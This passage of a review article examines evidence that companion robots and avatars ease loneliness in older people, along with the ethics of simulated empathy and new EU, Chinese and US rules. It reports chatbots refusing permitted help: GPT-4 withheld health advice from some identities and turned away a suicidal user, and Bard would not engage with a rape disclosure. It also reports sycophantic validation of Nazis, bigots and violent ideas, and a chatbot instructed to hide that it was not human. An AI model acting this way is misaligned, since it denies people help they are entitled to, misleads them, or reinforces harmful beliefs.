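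But people operated the avatar. Staff whom the company calls "health advocates" watched and listened through the tablet at any hour and typed what the animal should say. Software turned their words into speech, prompted them to ask set questions, such as whether the patient needed the bathroom, and suggested lines for these routines. One member of staff could monitor a dozen or more patients and talk with two at once. So the understanding in these conversations came from the staff. In an earlier trial of the product in people's homes, some users noticed that the conversation was better with some operators than with others.

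The patients with an avatar also received far more attention. Staff spent about an hour a day observing or talking to each of them, and research assistants visited them daily. Patients were assigned avatars by hospital unit rather than at random, and the groups differed from the start. For instance, 41% of the assessed patients in the avatar group had delirium when they joined the study, compared with 13% of the others. The researchers adjusted the loneliness result for sex, initial loneliness and cognitive test score, but not for differences in nursing between the units. One of the seven authors worked for Care.Coach, which makes the avatar.

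Bott and colleagues' result is encouraging for hospitals that want remote staff to keep patients company through a cartoon dog, but it doesn't show what would happen if software chose the dog's words.

### A robot whose replies came from people

Murayama and Takase's own trial has a stronger design but the same complication. They recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo and randomly assigned about half to have a small robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9). Psychological well-being also improved more with the robot, but depression did not.

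The control group hardly changed, even though the researchers had selected everyone for being lonely, so regression to the mean evidently had little effect here. This is a useful corrective to the example of the town, and it makes the benefit more believable than most reported in this field.

The trial does not show which part of the service produced the improvement. BOCCO emo passed each person's voice messages to trained operators, who wrote sympathetic answers for the robot to read out, and relatives could also send messages through it. Participants exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day, while the control group received no service. The trial supports giving lonely people a friendly object through which other people write to them. A group that received the same messages by telephone, or the same robot with software writing the replies, would have shown which part mattered. The effect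 was also less than half of the seven points the researchers had used to plan the study.

### Older people who use chatbots for company

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. In the previous three months, 168 had used a chatbot for company, to share their day or to seek reassurance. Most of them used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, rather than a companion app.

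Users had fewer relatives and friends to turn to than non-users, yet they were less lonely. The researchers measured human connectedness from 0 to 30 by asking how many relatives and friends people saw, confided in and could ask for help. They measured loneliness from 3 to 9. After adjusting for age, health, income, bereavement and other circumstances, their model predicted these averages:

| Human connectedness | Loneliness, non-users | Loneliness, users | Difference |
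|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Loneliness depends heavily on human ties in people who don't use chatbots, but only slightly in those who do. We would expect this if chatbots partly made up for missing company.

The same result could appear even if chatbots did not reduce loneliness, because a survey at one moment can't show whether people became less lonely after they started using one. Users were not lonelier than non-users, so the result doesn't fit the explanation that loneliness simply drove people to chatbots. But cheerful, curious people may be more willing to try a chatbot for company, and Chen and colleagues did not know how lonely anyone had been beforehand. Some people may also have tried a chatbot the previous year and stopped because it gave them no comfort, and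 they would count as non-users. People with many friends are already less lonely, which leaves less room for a difference to appear and could explain the pattern in the table.

The researchers recruited through health centres chosen partly for convenience, so the 39% who used chatbots for company is not an estimate for Guangzhou. Users who depended more on the chatbot were lonelier, which makes it harder to conclude that chatbots relieve loneliness. The survey does show that enough older people use general chatbots for company to justify a proper trial, which should measure how many human ties participants have at the start.

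Two registered trials would supply some of this evidence. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* is a randomised test of whether phone calls from a language model reduce loneliness among lower-income older people in a public care programme. *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, led from Peking University, randomly assigns whole villages to an AI companion or life as usual. Neither trial compares an expressive face with a neutral one.

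### Who evaluated ElliQ and Hyodol?

Public agencies have already put companions into many homes, often on thinner evidence than they would want for a medicine.

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey in which 80% of ElliQ users said they felt less lonely. Several of its authors worked for Intuition Robotics, which makes the device. ElliQ itself asked the questions, which may have made a frank answer feel rude, as in the old experiment on politeness to computers. Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied, and they used the device on more days than those who didn't. If none of the others felt less lonely, the figure for all 278 would be about 50%.

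NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics' press release *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023) gives a more dramatic figure. NYSOFA, the New York State Office for the Aging, provides the device to residents, so the release comes from a customer and its supplier. The figure is based on 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also among the 173. It is more likely the share of users who said they felt less lonely than the amount by which loneliness fell, because the company's questionnaire asks whether people agree that they feel less lonely with the robot. Someone who felt slightly less lonely would count the same as someone who felt much less lonely.

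A post on ElliQ's own blog describes surveying "a randomized group of users". Random selection makes the sample more representative, but it does not provide a comparison with people who had no robot. Baycrest, a Canadian centre for older people's care, has registered a randomised trial of ElliQ with a waiting-list control group, and the trial is listed as completed. In 2024, Broadbent and colleagues still wrote that such trials were needed.

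ElliQ has no face, so evidence about it wouldn't settle whether expressive faces help users. It looks like a small table lamp and, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, it swivels, nods and lights up. It does use sentiment analysis, but to help decide what to suggest and when.

Hyodol, a talking doll with a grandchild's persona, is widespread in South Korea, where the government subsidises technology for old-age care. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), all at universities or a university hospital, followed 278 users for about six months. Average depression scores fell from 6.69 to 5.05 out of 15, and average loneliness scores fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80. The number of users at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51.

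The study had no control group, and participants also received home-care visits and video interviews that included counselling. The first survey ran from December to March and the second from July to November, so some people may have felt better because winter was over. Jung and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. People who started more free conversations with the doll improved more, but they may have talked more because they were already recovering. Among the 14 participants whom clinicians had found to have significant depression, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly, though the group was too small to show much either way.

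Other evidence on care robots is mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Loneliness and depression improved more in the half with robots. The same review describes an analysis of Hyodol users in which the reductions were not statistically significant. UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026) describes a newer pilot in aged care, in which loneliness was 16% lower after five weeks. The article presents this result as encouraging but not definitive, which seems right. One resident called the companion a "really, really lovely person", which is evidence that the resident liked it.

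### Crediting one feature with the work of a whole product

Even if all of these benefits were real, it would be a mistake to credit them to empathy, and a bigger mistake to credit them to a face. For example, the hospital avatar, a dog, called a nurse when a patient needed the bathroom, and getting help in time may make a patient feel less alone regardless of the avatar's expression.

Users may not separate a companion robot's warmth from its usefulness. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, people said that reminders about meals and medicine from Hyodol, a companion doll, made them feel cared for. They also liked being told "welcome home! I've been waiting for you" when a door sensor was triggered. Removing the reminders to make room for a better face might well make the doll seem colder.

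The sensible test would compare the full product with a version that lacks one feature, but it would have to be very large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10, detecting a three-point benefit from a whole product takes about 180 people per group. If facial expression contributes one of those three points, detecting its effect takes about 1,600 per group, or perhaps half that if the analysis adjusts for starting scores. The eight trials that Gou and colleagues pooled had 611 people in total. No university team is likely to recruit thousands of lonely older people to test facial expressions. A company with that many devices in people's homes could more easily run the test by turning off the expressions for a random half of its users in a software update and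 asking everyone the same questions three months later.

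## Can simulated empathy harm the people it is meant to help?

Trials of companion agents have found modest benefits at best, and no trial can show that the agent's face caused them, so even a small harm could outweigh what an expressive avatar adds. Critics object that simulated empathy deceives people, can be misplaced, and may make users dependent on it. They also object that it requires a machine to watch and listen to users at home.

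### The deception argument

*In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that a robot wrongs older people when it pleases them by seeming to care. A friend who cries at our bad news comforts us partly because she can be hurt too. A robot does not share human frailty or mortality, so in Sparrow and Sparrow's view it can only imitate concern, and a woman who feels cared for by one is usually mistaken about what it is. Sparrow and Sparrow allow that if robots ever did have real emotions, there would presumably be nothing wrong with replacing human relationships with robot ones.

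Sparrow and Sparrow accept that, other things being equal, it is better for the woman to be happy than sad. But they think most people want to have friends, and would not settle for falsely believing that they do. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine gives you the illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. On this view, a robot's comfort does not improve the woman's life. It may even make her worse off, because she can't pursue what she wants without knowing what her situation really is. Anyone who sets out to deceive her, even to make her happy, also treats her as an object to be managed.

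Some designs are more deceptive than others. Barquero and colleagues told ChatGPT never to reveal that it was not human, which is an attempt to deceive, although E3VA's cartoon face makes it obvious that it isn't human. It is harder to call a sad expression a lie when the avatar openly says it is a program.

### When the user knows it is a machine

People take comfort from novels and films without believing the characters exist. An older man who knows his avatar is software may likewise enjoy its company, and if he wanted a pleasant conversation, he has had one.

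Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated this reply in a footnote. They compared an undeceived user's pleasure to that of an interesting view from the window, which is better than no view but a poor substitute for human contact. They wrote that no robot of the time could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours, though they thought more sophisticated ones probably could. Agents have improved since then, and many of the older people surveyed in Guangzhou had used a chatbot for company.

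A harder problem is that users can know an agent is artificial and still feel understood by it. Sparrow and Sparrow counted unconscious reactions among the "delusions" that make people feel cared for, so a user who says "it's only a computer" might still be deceived by their definition. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, cite a study in which schoolchildren called ChatGPT "supportive" while acknowledging that it was artificial. They distinguish an agent's "emotional plausibility", the illusion that it understands, from "emotional truth", the user's recognition that it does not feel anything. They object to designs that create the illusion without also supporting that recognition. For example, many chatbots reveal their replies gradually, as though someone were typing, and few explain why.

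Bhat and Long's standard is more workable. If causing any involuntary reaction counted as deception, a film that made its audience cry would be deceptive too. An avatar can meet Bhat and Long's standard by disclosing what it is, but doing so once may not be enough, because its face keeps looking concerned long after the disclosure.

Some objections remain when users know they are talking to a machine. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagined very old people cared for entirely by robots and called this a dystopia even if they were happy. This version of the argument rests on objective parts of a good life, such as respect and recognition from other people, which a resident can lack without being deceived. But it is an argument against replacing carers with machines, and is much weaker against an avatar that someone uses between visits.

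Sparrow and Sparrow proposed a practical test called a "deliberative poll", in which a representative group of older people would consider the question at length, with access to both robotics researchers and critics, and then vote. The choice would have to include alternatives such as more expensive human care, or human care for fewer hours, rather than only a robot or nothing. They thought such a group was very unlikely to approve most of the proposed uses of robots. The Swedish design workshops, in which 28 people described the companion they would like, were not a test of this kind, because nobody offered the participants a human alternative.

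### Dementia, white lies and consent

Some people can't remember what the agent is, so simulated empathy can't be defended in their case by saying that users know it isn't real. A mother may worry that her talking doll hasn't eaten, even though her daughter explained the day before that it is a machine.

Human carers face a similar problem. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) note in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that carers often resort to misdirection or white lies to provide necessary care, and ask whether robots should do the same. Suppose a widow asks every afternoon when her husband will be home. An agent that always told her the truth might make her hear of his death each day as if for the first time, while one that said he was at work would spare her this by lying.

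There are reasons to allow a nurse more freedom here than a program. The nurse chooses her words for one person on one occasion, sees how that person reacts and can explain herself to the family. A program applies its rule to everyone, and it may have misheard the question. It can often avoid both lying and causing distress by saying "Tell me about him." Designers also decide, long before this conversation, what the agent will pretend to be. A doll with a grandchild's persona, such as Hyodol, invites a false belief that a plain talking lamp does not. Inviting a false belief is worse than failing to correct one that arose by itself.

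Consent is difficult for similar reasons. In the early stages of dementia, many people can decide for themselves whether they want a companion agent. They can also say whether they would mind later being comforted by a machine they mistook for a person. Once someone can no longer decide, a relative or legal representative may have to agree on their behalf, but the person can still object by turning away, covering the screen or becoming upset. Staff should treat that as a refusal, even if the representative has consented. They shouldn't rely on the agent to notice these signs, because software easily misreads people with dementia.

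### Sympathy in the wrong place

An agent that discloses it is a machine can still express sympathy for the wrong thing. In *The Illusion of Empathy? Notes on Displays of Emotion in Human-Computer Interaction*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respond to people with 65 different identities. (Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper has almost the same title.) The identities covered race, religion, disability, wealth, body size and other categories, and some were tied to harmful ideologies. Writing as each person, the researchers asked for health care advice and a compliment. They also asked whether such a person would be offended at being called sensitive. They sent each message with and without an instruction to be an empathetic chatbot.

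The instruction changed the answers in a worrying way. GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and condemned Nazism when it replied to a despairing message from a self-described Nazi, but when instructed to be empathetic, it offered only sympathy. It also praised something about both a Muslim and an anti-Muslim user, and about both a gay and a homophobic one.

GPT-4 failed differently, by declining to give health care advice to users who described themselves as depressed, neurodivergent, fat or Confederate and telling them to talk to a professional or someone they trusted. A "neurotypical" user who sent the same message got 222 words of advice, with six steps.

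Sympathy for a Nazi is not always a mistake, though admiring his prejudice would be. A nurse would try to comfort a frightened patient whatever his politics, and might reasonably save the argument for later. In a care home, the more likely problem is a resident who says that a foreign carer has stolen her purse, when she has put it in a drawer herself. An avatar that looked indignant on her behalf might strengthen a false and hurtful suspicion. It would be safer for the avatar to respond to her worry with compassion, then offer to call someone to help her look.

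Cuadra and colleagues also used a classifier to score empathy on three measures: emotional reactions, interpretations (showing an understanding of the person's feelings) and explorations (asking about them). One test used a post by a 21-year-old man who saw no point in life. These are the average scores for replies by Reddit users and by GPT-4 when instructed to be empathetic:

| | Emotional reactions (0–2) | Interpretations (0–2) | Explorations (0–2) | Total (0–6) |
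|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4 | 1.92 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.95 |

GPT-4 has the higher total, but 61 of its 65 replies said it was sorry and could not help. The classifier gave full marks for emotional reaction to every reply from either model that contained "I'm sorry". A sentiment-driven avatar could easily have the same problem, showing a concerned face while the agent turned the user away. The researchers concluded that the models displayed emotion without showing much understanding. The test is good evidence of that for these replies, but it is also evidence that the classifier rewards a stock phrase.

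The identity test covered only those two models. In a separate test, the researchers sent 17 messages about abuse, insults and distress to six systems: Character.ai, Bing Chat, Bard, Replika, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Bard refused to engage with "I was raped" all five times. All of these models date from 2023, and their successors are so different that the individual refusals are weak evidence of how an agent built today would respond.

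Newer evidence suggests that the general problem has outlasted them. In early 2025, either Bhat or Long held ten exchanges with each of six chatbots, and they report that Character.AI and Replika sometimes responded warmly to messages about violent ideas. Because the audit covered 60 exchanges judged by one person, it can show that this happened but not how often. In the 2026 test of image-and-text models, the role of an older person produced more "fear" labels, which suggests that uneven treatment can also depend on age. A developer of a companion for older people could repeat the 65-identity test with older users' own circumstances, such as widowhood, deafness or a stroke, and check the avatar's facial expressions as well as its words.

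### Dependence and human contact

People can rely on a companion agent as harmlessly as they rely on a hearing aid. This reliance becomes a problem if the agent takes the place of friends, or if the user can't cope when it stops working. Ajeesh and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*, call the first problem "emotional substitution". They fear that an endlessly patient machine satisfies people's social needs just enough to stop them seeking deeper relationships, and makes real people seem hard work by comparison. Their paper is an opinion article with no new data.

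The four-week ChatGPT trial offers some support. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may also have turned to the chatbot more. A trial that limited daily use for a randomly chosen half of its participants would help show whether heavier use causes these outcomes.

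The ChatGPT trial used no animated face and did not focus on older people. In the Guangzhou survey, older people who depended more on their chatbot were lonelier, but either the dependence or the loneliness could have come first. In Bickmore and Picard's month-long study, people whose agent behaved in caring ways were more willing to keep using it, which suggests why a face might matter. Their willingness could be a sign of success or the start of dependence. To tell which, researchers would need to record how often people see friends and family, and how they manage during a week without the agent.

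Older people may lose human contact even if they never become attached to a machine. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that for some frail people, the only regular company comes from those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms. If robots did this work and staff used the free time to talk to residents, nobody would be worse off. But Sparrow and Sparrow expected managers to cut staff instead, because staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes at the time.

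This prediction was based on the economics of the sector, without a study of homes that had bought robots. Anyone can check it by counting staff hours and visits before and after a robot arrives. A public agency could make stable staffing a condition of paying for the device. Some products may even increase contact with other people. The BOCCO emo robot in Japan carried messages from relatives, for instance, and ElliQ encourages its users to call their families. Ajeesh and Joseph suggest that chatbots could follow a supportive reply by asking whether the user would like to talk to a friend about it.

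### What an agent records in a bedroom

A program needs little data to make a face expressive. To show concern for a few seconds, it needs only the user's latest remark or its own reply, and it can discard the emotion score once the face returns to neutral. Emo-H2A's language model ran on a small computer inside the robot, so the text of a conversation need not leave the room. This made the model slower, but the privacy may be worth a few seconds' delay. E3VA, by contrast, sends each message to ChatGPT.

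Almost every improvement described in earlier sections requires more recording:

- Ryan's camera takes ten images a second, which adds up to 9,000 in a 15-minute session.
- To judge whether a smile is unusual for a particular person, a system must store data from several earlier conversations.
- To start a conversation at a good moment, a companion needs a motion or door sensor, which also reveals when someone gets up at night.
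- To ask about the sister next week, it has to remember her.

In a bedroom, a camera may also capture someone undressing or using a commode. Microphones pick up visitors, staff and the person in the next bed, who may never have agreed to be monitored. A record of a resident's moods can be as sensitive as a medical file, especially if it appears to show depression or confusion. A wrong emotion label does little damage if it disappears after three seconds, but in a permanent file it could affect the resident's care for years.

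The people who might see such records include the manufacturer, the company that runs the language model, care staff and relatives. In the New York hospitals, remote workers watched and listened at any hour through the tablet that displayed the animated pet. Patients may have thought they were alone with a cartoon dog. Family access needs limits too. A woman might tell an avatar that she is angry with her son precisely because she doesn't want him to know.

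Sparrow and Sparrow accept that some people would rather be monitored by a device than by a stream of visitors, but they worry that relatives and carers will rely on the device and visit less. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania warns in *AI Companions*, a guide for professionals who work with older adults, that these programs collect users' preferences, location and communication history. Anyone being monitored should at least have a physical switch for the camera and microphone, and a say in who receives which data.

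### The EU AI Act

Whether the European Union's AI Act treats an agent as reading emotions depends on the kind of data it uses. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. A transcript is not biometric data, so a program that scores only the words falls outside the definition. If the systems described earlier were on sale in the EU, they would probably divide like this:

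| What the system analyses | Example | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | E3VA, Emo-H2A | No |
| The sound of the voice | Nikola | Probably, because tone can affect the estimate |
| The face | Ryan | Yes |
| Pulse, skin conductance and brain activity | The Auckland avatar | Yes |

This is an odd way to sort them if the aim is to protect what people feel. "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" reveals far more than a polite smile. The words are still personal data, so EU data protection law applies to them.

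Several duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots and virtual assistants must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that this duty applies whatever the system's risk level. A care home that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, which could include visitors. One product can trigger more than one of these duties, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* points out, so Ryan would need both notices. Feleppa's *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (2026) reports fines of up to €15 million for breaches.

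The exception for obvious cases is awkward to apply in eldercare. Under the Act, something is obvious if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would notice it. Most people would recognise a cartoon as artificial, but a photorealistic avatar such as Ann-Sophie might need an explicit notice. Under the Act's preamble, providers should also consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the agent is meant for them, so a company selling to dementia wards would be unwise to rely on the exception.

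The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which will bring stricter duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amending law postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline published by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is also a workplace, so a companion that reads residents' faces should not analyse the staff as well.

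### China's rules on human-like agents

China's rules depend on the kind of relationship an agent offers. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They apply to text, images, audio and video, so text-only companions are covered too. Customer service and question-answering programs are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

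The Measures encourage companionship for older people and also regulate it. Article 15 requires providers to guide older users in healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. Under other articles, which protect users of every age, providers may not aim to replace social contact or flatter people into emotional dependence. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to prolong the conversation. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but the Measures apply it to everyone.

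According to Mayer Brown (2026), an earlier draft would have barred providers from offering older users a simulation of their relatives. The final text keeps such a ban only for minors, which leaves room for a doll that plays the grandchild. The draft might well have ruled out such a doll.

Under the Measures, safety also conflicts with privacy. If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage her to seek help. If her life is clearly in danger, or she is suffering a serious financial loss, it must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact. The provider can't do either without monitoring what she says. But providers must let users copy and delete their conversations, and need consent to share them with third parties unless another law allows it. They also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information.

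The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed, although the authorities can also suspend a service. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on more precise regulation of these services, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable users and propose adding a person's mental condition. This would make sense for dementia, since a forgetful 60-year-old may need more protection than an alert 85-year-old. A separate Chinese draft on avatars would require measures against addiction and leaks of personal data, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*.

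### State laws in the United States

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A proactive companion like ElliQ seems to fit this description. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

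California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, and a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. It also requires reminders every three hours to take a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors. People who are harmed by a violation can sue.

Neither law makes special provision for older users. A notice every three hours is useful to someone who has lost track of time, but a person with dementia may forget it within minutes. That person depends heavily on whoever sets up the device, chooses its persona and decides when to switch it off.
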